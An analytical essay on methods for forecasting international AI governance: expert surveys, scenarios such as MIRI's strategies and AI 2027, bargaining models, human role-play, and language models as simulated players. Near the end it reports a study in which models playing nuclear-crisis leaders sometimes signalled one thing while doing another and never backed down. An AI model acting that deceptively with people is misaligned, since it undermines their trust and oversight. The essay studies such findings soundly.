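In the questionnaire, respondents also said how each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. For three of the events, their answers leaned clearly in one direction on governance and at least somewhat on capability.

| Event | Effect on capability | Effect on governance | World it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
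| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence | Regulated Bipolarity |
| Binding treaty | 43% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence | Regulated Bipolarity, weakly |
| US–China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect fragmentation | Contested Hegemony |

The respondents did not think of the axes as independent, although a grid makes them look that way. If 46% expect concentration and 20% expect coherence, multiplying the two gives 9% who expect both, but this assumes the two views are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

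These answers are also conditional. Respondents were asked what a serious AI accident would do if one happened, so a person could answer "much more coherence" while thinking that such an accident has a 5% chance. But the summary describes more than 70% of respondents as calling an accident the most likely trigger for change, which they weren't asked about.

### Why a slider position is not a probability

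A mean of 32 on the governance scale is an average slider position, not the probability that experts give to coherent governance. Three hypothetical respondents show the difference. Anna is sure that the world will have a patchwork in which some countries share some rules, so she puts the slider at 30. Ben thinks there is a 30% chance of full coherence and a 70% chance of complete fragmentation, and he reports the average, 30. Clara agrees with Ben but reports the most likely outcome, so she chooses 0. If asked for the chance that all major countries will follow common, enforced rules in 2035, Anna would say close to zero, while Ben and Clara would say 30%. Slider positions therefore do not reliably show whether experts agree.

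The share of people below the midpoint isn't a probability either. If every respondent thought fragmentation slightly more likely than coherence and moved the slider a little to that side, 100% would be below the midpoint, though none would be confident. CFR asked how confident people were, on a five-step scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident", and found a good deal of humility. These ratings help interpret the answers, but nobody will be able to score the answers in 2035, because there is no rule for deciding whether governance that year is a 32 or a 45.

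One question in the survey comes much closer to a forecast. It asks how likely it is that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will be in force that places binding obligations on the development or deployment of the most advanced AI, with verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". It gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards as a comparison. This wording would nearly pass the clairvoyance test, but it leaves unclear whether compulsory reporting would be enough. The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to report to a joint conference, which goes beyond voluntary reporting but falls far short of nuclear inspections.

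Respondents answered in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Brandt and Segal's written results give no figure for this question, even though it is the survey's most direct question about a strong international agreement. They report which actor respondents expected to drive a binding framework, but that question began with "if", so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought such a framework was. Even a full count would be vague, as verbal probabilities usually are, and CFR could have avoided this by asking for a percentage.

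### Four strategies and one dated story

CFR's axes describe things that no single government controls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, organised its scenarios around what governments might choose to do. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out four. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop advanced AI development together and eventually use them. In US National Project, the US government races to develop the technology and control it worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

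The MIRI team rated the danger on each path.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings describe how good each path would be if the world were on it. The team favours a halt and lists "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the low ratings apply to a halt that is in place, not to an attempt at one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a working halt and 40% under Light-Touch, and that an attempt at a halt has a 10% chance of success. If failure leaves the world on Light-Touch, attempting a halt carries a 36.5% risk of catastrophe. That is much worse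 than 5% but still better than not trying, provided the attempt doesn't make the fallback more dangerous. It would be a mistake to read the table as a forecast, or to reject the halt merely because it is improbable.

The document makes one testable prediction: Light-Touch is unstable, because governments will get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. American policy since then only partly fits this. The government has claimed early access to models and a role in overseeing companies, but both through voluntary schemes.

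*AI 2027* takes a third form, a single story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published it in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, and they also drew on role-play games. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research, and it splits into two endings late in 2027. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one was unlikely.

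A scenario can be graded if it gives dates and quantities. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario early in 2026, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that rate had continued, an event set two years after the scenario's publication would arrive after about 37 months, in May 2028. The grading mainly covered the speed of AI progress, which is easier to measure than what governments do.

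Of the story's predictions about governments, those about motives have been the most accurate. It predicted that American and Chinese leaders would treat AI as a race. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, describes American leaders whose main worry about China is technological competition, and a Chinese government that sees calls to slow down as a bid for American dominance. But this was already true in early 2025, so a forecaster who predicted no change would also have been right.

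Predictions of specific events have been less accurate. The summary of AI 2027 describes China sending all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles in to one site during 2026, until the site holds a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By December 2026 there was no public sign of such a site. The November 2026 US rule on remote access targeted Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, which suggests that China's computing is more scattered than the scenario described.

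Diplomacy started earlier than in the story. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue. In the story, American officials don't consider what an arms-control treaty with China might look like until August 2027, and the US government takes a share in overseeing OpenBrain only after a leak that October. The real White House accord came a year sooner than that but is only voluntary, and CFR's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that it won't slow companies down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead benefits them. Governments therefore began to act sooner than in the story, even though the technology had advanced more slowly during 2025 than it does there.

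People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of the success of an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right but lists some exceptions, including one about governance. The 2021 scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. Foreseeing the policy at all was impressive, though an error of a year and a half would make a forecast wrong on most questions with a deadline. The verdict also deserves less weight because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and because people remember the 2021 scenario that came true and forget the ones that didn't.

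### Five likely steps make an unlikely story

A story written by asking what happens next can be convincing at every step and improbable as a whole. Take a path to a US–China treaty: a serious AI accident happens, both governments publicly blame inadequate safeguards, they open negotiations, they sign a treaty with inspections, and it enters into force. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is

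$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

For the complete story to have an 80% chance, each step would need about 96%.

The story is still a reasonable choice, because if each step can go only two ways, the sequence in which all five happen is the most likely of the 32 possible. But the chance that exactly one step goes differently is 41%, higher than the chance that none does. The chance that at most one does is 74%, which helps explain why a detailed scenario can seem broadly right afterwards even when it has failed as a prediction. For a treaty, being broadly right may not be enough, because if the fourth step fails, there is no treaty.

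Readers rarely multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps to judge how likely the whole scenario is. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In one version, 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They could not be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

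They also tested 115 professional analysts from companies, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Many of the analysts used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the more specific event, the invasion and suspension together, which was more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

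Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group probably had trouble imagining why relations would break down, while the second group was given a reason. If the first group had overlooked Poland, 0.14% was too low, and a scenario that reminded them of it would have improved their forecasts. The outcome can't settle which group was nearer the truth, because both estimates were for very unlikely events and neither country suspended relations in 1983. The experiment establishes only that the two averages cannot both be right.

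Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that the Linda problem exploits the several meanings of "probable" in ordinary speech. Tversky and Kahneman's own data give the objection some support. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents committed the fallacy when asked what percentage of people fitted each description, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 people fitted it. A panel can apply this finding by imagining 100 versions of the coming decade and counting those in which a treaty enters into force. It then counts how many of those include an accident beforehand, which makes it clear that the second number cannot exceed the first.

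### Splitting an event into its parts

Scenarios can raise a probability in another way, by dividing one event into several vivid versions. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with a model called support theory. In the model, people judge a possibility by how much evidence for it comes to mind, its support $s$. The judged probability of $A$ against its alternative $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

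Splitting $A$ into specific versions $A_1$ and $A_2$ brings more evidence to mind, so $s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2)$. Suppose "a treaty" has a support of 1 and "no treaty" has 9, so the judged chance of a treaty is 10%. If "a treaty after an accident" and "a treaty for any other reason" each get a support of 1, the judged chance rises to 2 out of 11, or 18%, even though nothing about the world has changed.

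Whether splitting a category into parts improves an estimate depends on whether the original estimate was too low or too high. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the shares of deaths in the United States due to different causes. The students put natural causes at 58% when asked about them as a whole, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true share is above 90%, so splitting the category made their estimate more accurate. Splitting unnatural causes also raised the students' total, but that estimate was already too high, so it became less accurate.

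Tetlock's 2005 book reports scenario experiments with political forecasters. In one, he asked specialists and non-specialists about the future of Canada at a time when Quebec might have seceded. They gave probabilities for broad outcomes, then worked through more detailed versions of how the country might stay together or break up. The probabilities of the detailed versions added up to well over 100%. Correcting for something people had overlooked would have moved probability from one outcome to another without raising the total, so the increase cannot be such a correction. Canada stayed together, so the extra probability on a break-up also made the forecasts worse.

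Open-mindedness had made the foxes better forecasters in Tetlock's main study, but it also made them more susceptible to scenarios than the hedgehogs. Foxes could see how each story might happen and gave it some credit, whereas hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory. An organisation that recruits open-minded forecasters for their accuracy and then gives them many scenarios may therefore make their forecasts less accurate.

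The order of the questions in CFR's survey could produce a similar effect. The two slider questions come first, so the four worlds cannot have influenced those answers. But the treaty question follows a section that asks respondents to imagine seven events, including an accident, a US–China crisis and the adoption of a binding treaty. Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In an experiment by John Carroll before the 1976 US presidential election, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. The size of any effect on the treaty question is unknown, but CFR could have measured it by asking half the respondents that question first.

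### Preparing without predicting

Scenario writers can reply that all this is irrelevant because they aren't trying to predict. The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* says that the real 2035 might vaguely resemble one of its worlds, but that its main purpose is to understand how today's choices could make the future better or worse. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, likewise calls its AI scenarios "not predictive". Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to consider what they would do if an extreme development occurred, rather than which developments are most likely.

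This is a good defence for two kinds of decision. Some precautions cost so little compared with the loss they would prevent that even a small probability justifies them. A plan that costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage is worth having at any probability above 1%, so there is no need to settle whether the event has a 3% or a 15% chance. Other measures are useful in every scenario. A law that makes AI companies report serious incidents to their own government would help in all four of CFR's scenarios, so a government can adopt it without deciding which one will occur.

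Most expensive choices are more useful in some scenarios than in others. Training several hundred inspectors for foreign data centres, for example, would be useful mainly in the two scenarios with coherent governance. A government choosing between inspectors and stronger domestic cyber defences needs to know roughly how likely those scenarios are. If the scenarios come without probabilities, each official has to guess, and the experiments on splitting suggest that officials will favour the most vividly described scenario.

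Scenario writers don't always use their scenarios only for preparation either. Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, yet they urge governments to act on the most challenging ones partly because of their "increasing plausibility". That is a claim about likelihood, so it needs evidence from outside the scenarios. They cite the pace of recent progress and the views of scientists, which is the right sort of evidence, but the workshop's scenarios don't add to it.

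Controlled studies are the better guide to whether scenarios help people prepare, though there are few of them and most measure something narrower than preparedness. People more often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners had imagined a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. Shell is a single case, and it became famous because the scenario came true.

The psychologist Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. He argued that detail makes an unfamiliar future seem more credible, and that this bias offsets people's overconfidence about the familiar one. If he is right, scenarios should be most helpful to people who are nearly certain, such as an official who puts the chance of any US–China limit on AI at zero. They could also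 worsen estimates that were already reasonable.

In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave 252 management students a strategic decision. Scenario planning made the students less sensitive to whether the problem was framed in terms of gains or losses. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport specialists to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The specialists tended to change their minds in the direction that a particular scenario favoured. Using several scenarios did not reliably lower their confidence, though it did make them keener on flexible investments. A preference for flexibility is useful when planning around AI rules that may change, but the shift towards whatever a single scenario favoured is a reason to be wary of reading *AI 2027* alone.

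The test closest to forecasting world politics took place in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to training in probability, training in scenarios or no training. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course helped somewhat more. The result supports scenario thinking when it comes with explicit warnings about the errors Tetlock had found, which most published scenarios lack.

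Scenario exercises may also improve how people judge the past. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to go through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and estimate how likely a violent outcome still was at each stage. Experts who first divided the violent outcomes into kinds, such as conventional or nuclear fighting, gave higher probabilities than those who did not. People who know how a crisis ended tend to think it was bound to end that way, so raising the probabilities here counteracts a common error. Nobody can check the estimates, though, because the crisis happened only once.

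These studies mostly measured judgements soon after the exercise. They did not follow governments for years to see whether those with scenarios coped better with events, which is the benefit claimed in defence of scenarios. Until a study does this, the case for scenarios as preparation depends mainly on argument. A panel that wants both scenarios and usable probabilities has to keep the scenarios from distorting the probabilities. It can ask its members for probabilities before they read the scenarios and have them revise afterwards, making sure that the probabilities of all the alternatives total 100%. A member who raises the chance of a treaty should be able to name the path they had missed and the outcome that has become less likely.

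## Simulating the parties with models and role-play

A scenario writer decides what each government will do next. Forecasters can instead describe what each party to a negotiation wants and work out what they would agree to. Some use a formula to do this, and others ask people to play the parties and observe what they decide.

### A formula for a compromise

Bargaining formulas need three numbers for each party: the outcome it wants on a scale from 0 to 100 ($x$), its power to influence the result ($c$), and how much it cares about the issue, called salience ($s$). Researchers get these numbers from official documents and from negotiators and specialists, who may know what each side wants even if they can't say how the talks will end.

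Suppose the United States, China and the EU are negotiating over inspections of AI data centres. The possible outcomes run from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (inspectors can enter any site without notice). The figures are invented.

| Party | Position $x$ | Power $c$ | Interest $s$ | Weight $cs$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| China | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| EU | 90 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

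The compromise rule averages the positions, weighting each by power times interest:

$$\frac{\sum c_i s_i x_i}{\sum c_i s_i}=\frac{24+12.6+40.5}{1.68}\approx 46$$

Alternatively, the forecaster can use the weighted median. They add up the weights, starting with the party that wants the least inspection, until the sum passes half the total, here 0.84. China's weight is only 0.63, and adding the American weight of 0.60 brings the sum to 1.23, so the prediction is the American position, 40.

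Extreme demands shift the compromise but often leave the median unchanged. If the EU asked for 100 instead of 90, the compromise would rise to 49 and the median would stay at 40. Both results depend heavily on who takes part. If Washington and Beijing negotiated without the EU, the compromise would fall to 30 and the median to 20.

Neither rule predicts whether there will be a deal. A forecaster can calculate a weighted average of any set of positions, including those of governments that would never sign anything. The political scientist Christopher Achen showed that the compromise rule approximates a standard solution in bargaining theory when failure to agree would be very bad for everyone. A forecaster who uses the rule therefore assumes that the parties badly need an agreement.

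One can check that assumption by asking what each party would get if the talks failed. Suppose failure means no inspections, or 0 on the scale, and each government cares only about how far the result is from its own position. China wants 20, so it would be as unhappy with 40 as with 0 and would reject anything higher than 40. The predicted compromise of 46 would then fail. If the United States or the EU drafted the text and China could only accept or refuse it, the result would be 40. If China drafted it, the result would be 20, which the other two would still prefer to no inspections. But if China expected failure to start an arms race it might lose, it could accept 46 or more. The chance of a deal depends mostly on what governments expect to happen without one, which the table leaves out.

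### Adding rounds of bargaining

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has been developing a more elaborate model since the 1980s, in which parties can change their positions under pressure. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) describes a recent version, the Predictioneer's Game. It uses each party's position, power and interest, and adds an estimate of its flexibility.

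The model takes the parties two at a time. One party can propose that the other change its position, and the other accepts or makes a counter-proposal. The first party then offers a compromise or uses coercion, which causes losses. If it offers a compromise, the other party can settle or use coercion itself. A party that faces coercion either retaliates or gives in. No party knows for certain whether another prefers coercion to negotiation, or whether it would retaliate, so each revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule as the rounds go on. With 16 parties, each round has 240 of these games.

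In the invented case, Washington might threaten tighter chip controls unless China moved from 20 to 35. If China gave in, the compromise rule would give 52 instead of 46. The simulation stops when the average party expects to be worse off after another round, or when a party with a veto would rather stop. The final prediction is an average of the results from the rounds around that point.

Sprinz and colleagues write that this model and its predecessors have predicted outcomes accurately "over ninety percent of the time". Bueno de Mesquita is a co-author of that paper, and the claim relies partly on confidential work for clients, which outsiders can't check. It also depends on what counts as accurate. If a forecast only has to name the correct side of a two-sided dispute, guessing would succeed half the time. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used an early version, reported in 1995 that the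 agency's ordinary analysis was also right about 90% of the time. He thought the model's advantage was precision, because it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. The 90% figure alone is therefore not evidence that the model forecasts better than the people who supply its inputs.

Outsiders have also found it hard to test the model because the software is proprietary. In 2011 Jason Scholz and two colleagues published a reconstruction of the older version, which they had to piece together from incomplete published descriptions.

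### Tests on European Union law

Researchers have used EU decisions to compare many models on the same cases. *The European Union Decides*, edited by Robert Thomson and three colleagues in 2006, covers 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals by the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. In a chapter of the book, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, Achen (2009) explains that the aim was to set out the rival models and then see how well each predicted the actual decisions.

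Some were bargaining models like the compromise rule, and others were procedural models, which predict the result from the formal rules on who may propose, amend or block a law. The compromise rule was among the most accurate, and even a plain average of the positions did well. The procedural models mostly did badly. Elaborate models in which governments trade concessions improved little, if at all, on the compromise rule. The best models still missed by more than 20 points on average, which on the inspection scale could be the difference between visits to declared sites and almost none.

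Slapin argues in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that the comparison may have unfairly favoured averages. If interviewers misjudge several governments' positions, their errors partly cancel out in an average. A procedural prediction can depend on one decisive government, so an error about that government may not be offset by others. In the invented case, placing China at 25 instead of 20 would raise the maximum inspection it would accept from 40 to 50, but would raise the compromise by only 2.

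To see how much measurement error matters, Slapin simulated sets of 150 issues in which a procedural model was correct by construction, then added random errors to the positions and outcomes. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale, the analysis always favoured the correct model. At 4 points it did so in 77% of simulations, and at 8 points in fewer than 2%. He thinks 8 points is about the least error one could expect in the real data.

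Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, accept that the problem matters but dispute several of Slapin's assumptions and maintain that the bargaining models do predict better. Someone who only wants a forecast doesn't have to settle this, because estimates of what Washington or Beijing wants will always contain errors, and a rule that predicts well despite them is useful even if governments don't bargain the way it assumes.

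According to Slapin, the researchers asked their informants for both the governments' positions and the outcome. A person who knows how a dispute ended may remember the winners as more powerful or more committed than they seemed at the time, so a good fit to past decisions is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast published beforehand. EU members also negotiate with each other constantly under settled rules and usually reach some decision. The compromise rule's assumption that failure to agree is very damaging therefore fits them much better than it fits the United States and China.

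Later researchers extended the EU data to 125 proposals, and Thomson's *Resolving controversy in the European Union* retested procedural and bargaining models on the larger Union of 27 members. The bargaining models have generally remained more accurate in this later work. But these are still negotiations in which governments expect to agree.

### Forecasting the Paris climate talks

The Paris climate conference of December 2015 is more comparable to talks about AI, because any large government could have walked away. Sprinz and colleagues also published their forecasts in October and November, before the final round began.

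They divided the talks into 13 issues, each with a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much climate finance rich countries would promise. They then estimated the positions of 16 countries and blocs from 185 documents and from interviews. They fed these estimates into the Predictioneer's Game and into a second model, the Exchange Model, in which a government gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for support on one it cares more about. In AI talks, for example, China might accept stricter inspections in exchange for looser chip controls. The Exchange Model starts from the compromise rule, finds the swaps that both partners prefer to any alternative, shifts the positions accordingly and repeats this for ten rounds. One version allowed swaps between any two issues, and another only between related issues.

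The team also surveyed specialists in September. It invited 104 people, and 38 replied, about a quarter of whom were negotiators. The respondents said where they expected each issue to end up.

| Forecast | Average error | Issues within 10 points | Issues missed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Always answering 50 | 18.8 | 4 | 1 |
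| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Experts taken individually | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, any issues | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |

Always answering 50 would have done about as well as the better models. Sprinz and colleagues did not score this rule, but its score can be calculated from their data. This is a poor result for two methods that needed hundreds of estimates, although with only 13 issues the differences could easily be luck. The averaged experts' lead over the models was not statistically significant either.

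The paper's main finding is that, on all 13 issues, the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts were on average. This was guaranteed, because forecasts that are too high cancel out ones that are too low, so the error of an average can never be larger than the average of the errors. The more useful result is that averaging cut the error by 28%, which is a lot for a step that takes almost no extra work once the survey is done.

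The models and the experts did well on different issues. The Paris text sets a goal of balancing greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which the team coded as 80 on the scale for 2100. The models predicted between 85 and 91, while the experts' average was 33. On finance, the experts were close, predicting 17 when the outcome was 20. That score stood for an unspecified increase on the existing promise of $100 billion a year. The Predictioneer's Game predicted 55, which would have meant nearly $300 billion. The experts may have known that rich countries would not commit to a figure like that, whatever their stated positions implied.

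Scoring the outcomes was difficult too. The team asked 12 outside experts to place the final text on the same scales, and six did. Their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, so the researchers coded the text themselves, although they had also made the forecasts. One negotiator told them that delegates spent much of the next conference, in May 2016, working out what they had agreed in Paris. Vague wording helps governments reach an agreement but makes forecasts of the agreement's content hard to score. The same would very likely be true of an AI treaty.

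The comparison covered only what the text would contain, but the Exchange Model can also give some indication of whether there will be a text. When two parties trade concessions, they can make a third party better or worse off. If important parties lose more from such trades than they gain, the model's users expect resistance. Before the failed Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, Frans Stokman, one of the model's developers, used it to identify two issues that would block a comprehensive deal: whether the new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make verifiable cuts. Bueno de Mesquita also predicted failure. Two correct forecasts of one conference are encouraging, but they can't show how often such warnings are false alarms.

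A perfect forecast of the Paris Agreement's text would not have predicted that the United States would leave the agreement in 2020, rejoin in 2021 and leave again in January 2026. A model of the governments that negotiated in 2015 contained no information about who would win later American elections.

It is also unclear whether either model describes how the parties bargained. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, point out that researchers had tested such models only on final outcomes, even though shifts in the parties' positions are central to them. In Paris, a model based on trading and a model based on coercion made errors of about the same size, so a government can't use that result to decide whether to offer China a trade or threaten it.

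### People acting out a dispute

A formula can include only the moves its designer thought of. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested whether people playing the parties would predict decisions better. The players, mostly students, read a short description of a real conflict and their role in it. They then met and negotiated in those roles, and their decision became the forecast. The conflicts included a pay dispute in American football, a quarrel between neighbouring countries over river water, and a protest by Dutch artists who occupied a museum. The researchers disguised the cases so that participants would not recognise them.

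In Green's 2002 comparison, 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts about six conflicts, and 933 people produced 158 forecasts by role-play. Later studies by Green and Armstrong added conflicts and methods. In structured analogies, experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each is and note how it ended, and an administrator derives the forecast from their answers. In "role thinking", people try to imagine each party's point of view without acting it out.

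| Method | Study | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' unaided judgement | 2002 | 6 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 2002 | 6 | 37% |
| Role-players | 2002 | 6 | 64% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 2007 | 8 | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 2007 | 8 | 46% |
| Experts using role thinking | 2011 | 9 | 31% |
| Role-players | 2011 | 9 | 60% |

Guessing among the listed outcomes would have been right about 28% of the time. Unaided experts barely beat that, much as Tetlock's experts had struggled to outperform simple rules. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had personal experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time.

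The most informative result is that role thinking, in which people imagine the other side's point of view, did little better than chance. Groups who acted out the roles were right about twice as often. Green and Armstrong explain that one person can't think through a whole series of moves and reactions. An official who tries to imagine how Beijing would respond to an inspection proposal may learn less than a group that spends an hour negotiating over it.

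The evidence has serious limits. The 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study were repeated attempts at only six problems, so a few unusual conflicts could account for much of the difference. Researchers who knew the outcomes wrote the descriptions and the lists of possible decisions, and could have unintentionally given hints. The study tested game theorists working from short descriptions, not a fully specified game-theoretic model. Role-play forecasts came from groups and most of the others came from individuals, but pooling knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since collaboration did not make experts more accurate when they used structured analogies.

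It is unclear how far the results apply to AI treaties. Most of the conflicts were disputes over pay, business or a protest, in which students could plausibly behave like the real participants. Students may be much worse at playing the leaders of China's Communist Party.

A role-play that ends in a rare event also needs combining with the base rate. Suppose treaties of some kind come out of 10% of comparable negotiations, and role-players correctly predict 80% of the treaties and 80% of the failures, which is generous. If a role-play ends in a treaty, Bayes' rule gives

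$$\frac{0.10\times0.80}{0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.20}\approx 31\%$$

The role-play has tripled the estimate, but failure is still more than twice as likely as a treaty.

### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the race to build very powerful AI. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed it from 2017 onwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

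Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research among projects on a chart of possible technologies. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's and can keep some secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Near the end, teams may reach AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

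Cooperation was difficult, and players usually achieved it only when a government took control of its companies or partnered with them. The two governments often started negotiating just before one side completed the most advanced AI, and under that time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. Players agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly in only a few games.

Those agreements often broke. In a "defection check", the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort the players had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. A typical move was for a company to sign a treaty against risky research and secretly continue the research.

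American elections were another cause of failure. The game holds one every two turns, decided by a dice roll that accounts for events such as unemployment. A new president often abandoned the previous strategy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democrat to a Republican was usually the most damaging to existing agreements. Sometimes the side losing the AI race attacked the leader because it believed the leader's AI would threaten its survival.

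The best endings followed early efforts to build trust and agreements with strong verification. Pausing development before AI reached the most advanced level also tended to help. But no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI held back because of an imminent danger, even though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

### Why 43 games give no frequency for the world

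The study's records are too incomplete to count how many games ended in a lasting agreement, let alone to use that share as a probability. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings come mainly from what three people remembered and then discussed. The study gives no figures for how agreements fared, only words such as "usually" and "often".

A full count would still reflect the game's rules. The designers deliberately made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game usually reacted late. The defection check reminds every signatory that it could cheat. Real governments know this too, but they also face officials who resist, allies who object and leaks whose damage takes years to repair. With different rules, the same players might have kept more of their promises.

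The players also had similar backgrounds. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Most of the games took place in Britain, the United States or online, and none were recorded in China. In these games, China was about as careful with AI safety as the United States or more so, and its policy was steadier. The games provide almost no evidence about whether this is true of the real China, because they show how mainly Western players imagine it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that even American players struggled to switch convincingly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this could push the stories in particular directions.

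Statisticians have a formula for how much repeated observations are worth when they share causes. If the results of any two games have a correlation of $\rho$ because of common rules, facilitators and types of player, $n$ games carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between games were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the 43 games would provide about as much information as 3.2 independent games. A thousand more would raise this only to 3.3. To learn more, researchers would need different designers, facilitators and players, ideally including Chinese officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call for other teams to build and run their own games.

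The game is mainly for teaching and doesn't supply probabilities. Forecasters can also use it to find ways an agreement might fail, such as secret research by one party or an attack by the side that is losing the race, but they need evidence about the real governments to judge how likely each one is.

### Language models as players

Researchers can now replace human players with language models, which are cheap enough to play thousands of games. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several OpenAI models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they differed in important details and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the members agreed far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive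 sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, which is a serious fault in a method for predicting how particular leaders would negotiate.

Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer ones play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They reasoned in some detail about each other's intentions and sometimes signalled one thing and did another, but no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. Real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. A simulation using models that never back down will probably underestimate how often governments reach agreements that require a concession.

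Both studies concern military crises, and neither tests whether language models can predict the result of a real negotiation. For a fair test, researchers would take several dozen negotiations that ended after a model's training data stops, have the model play the parties many times in each, and score the frequency of each simulated result against what the governments did. No such study seems to exist for international agreements.

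## Conditional forecasts that join scenarios to probabilities

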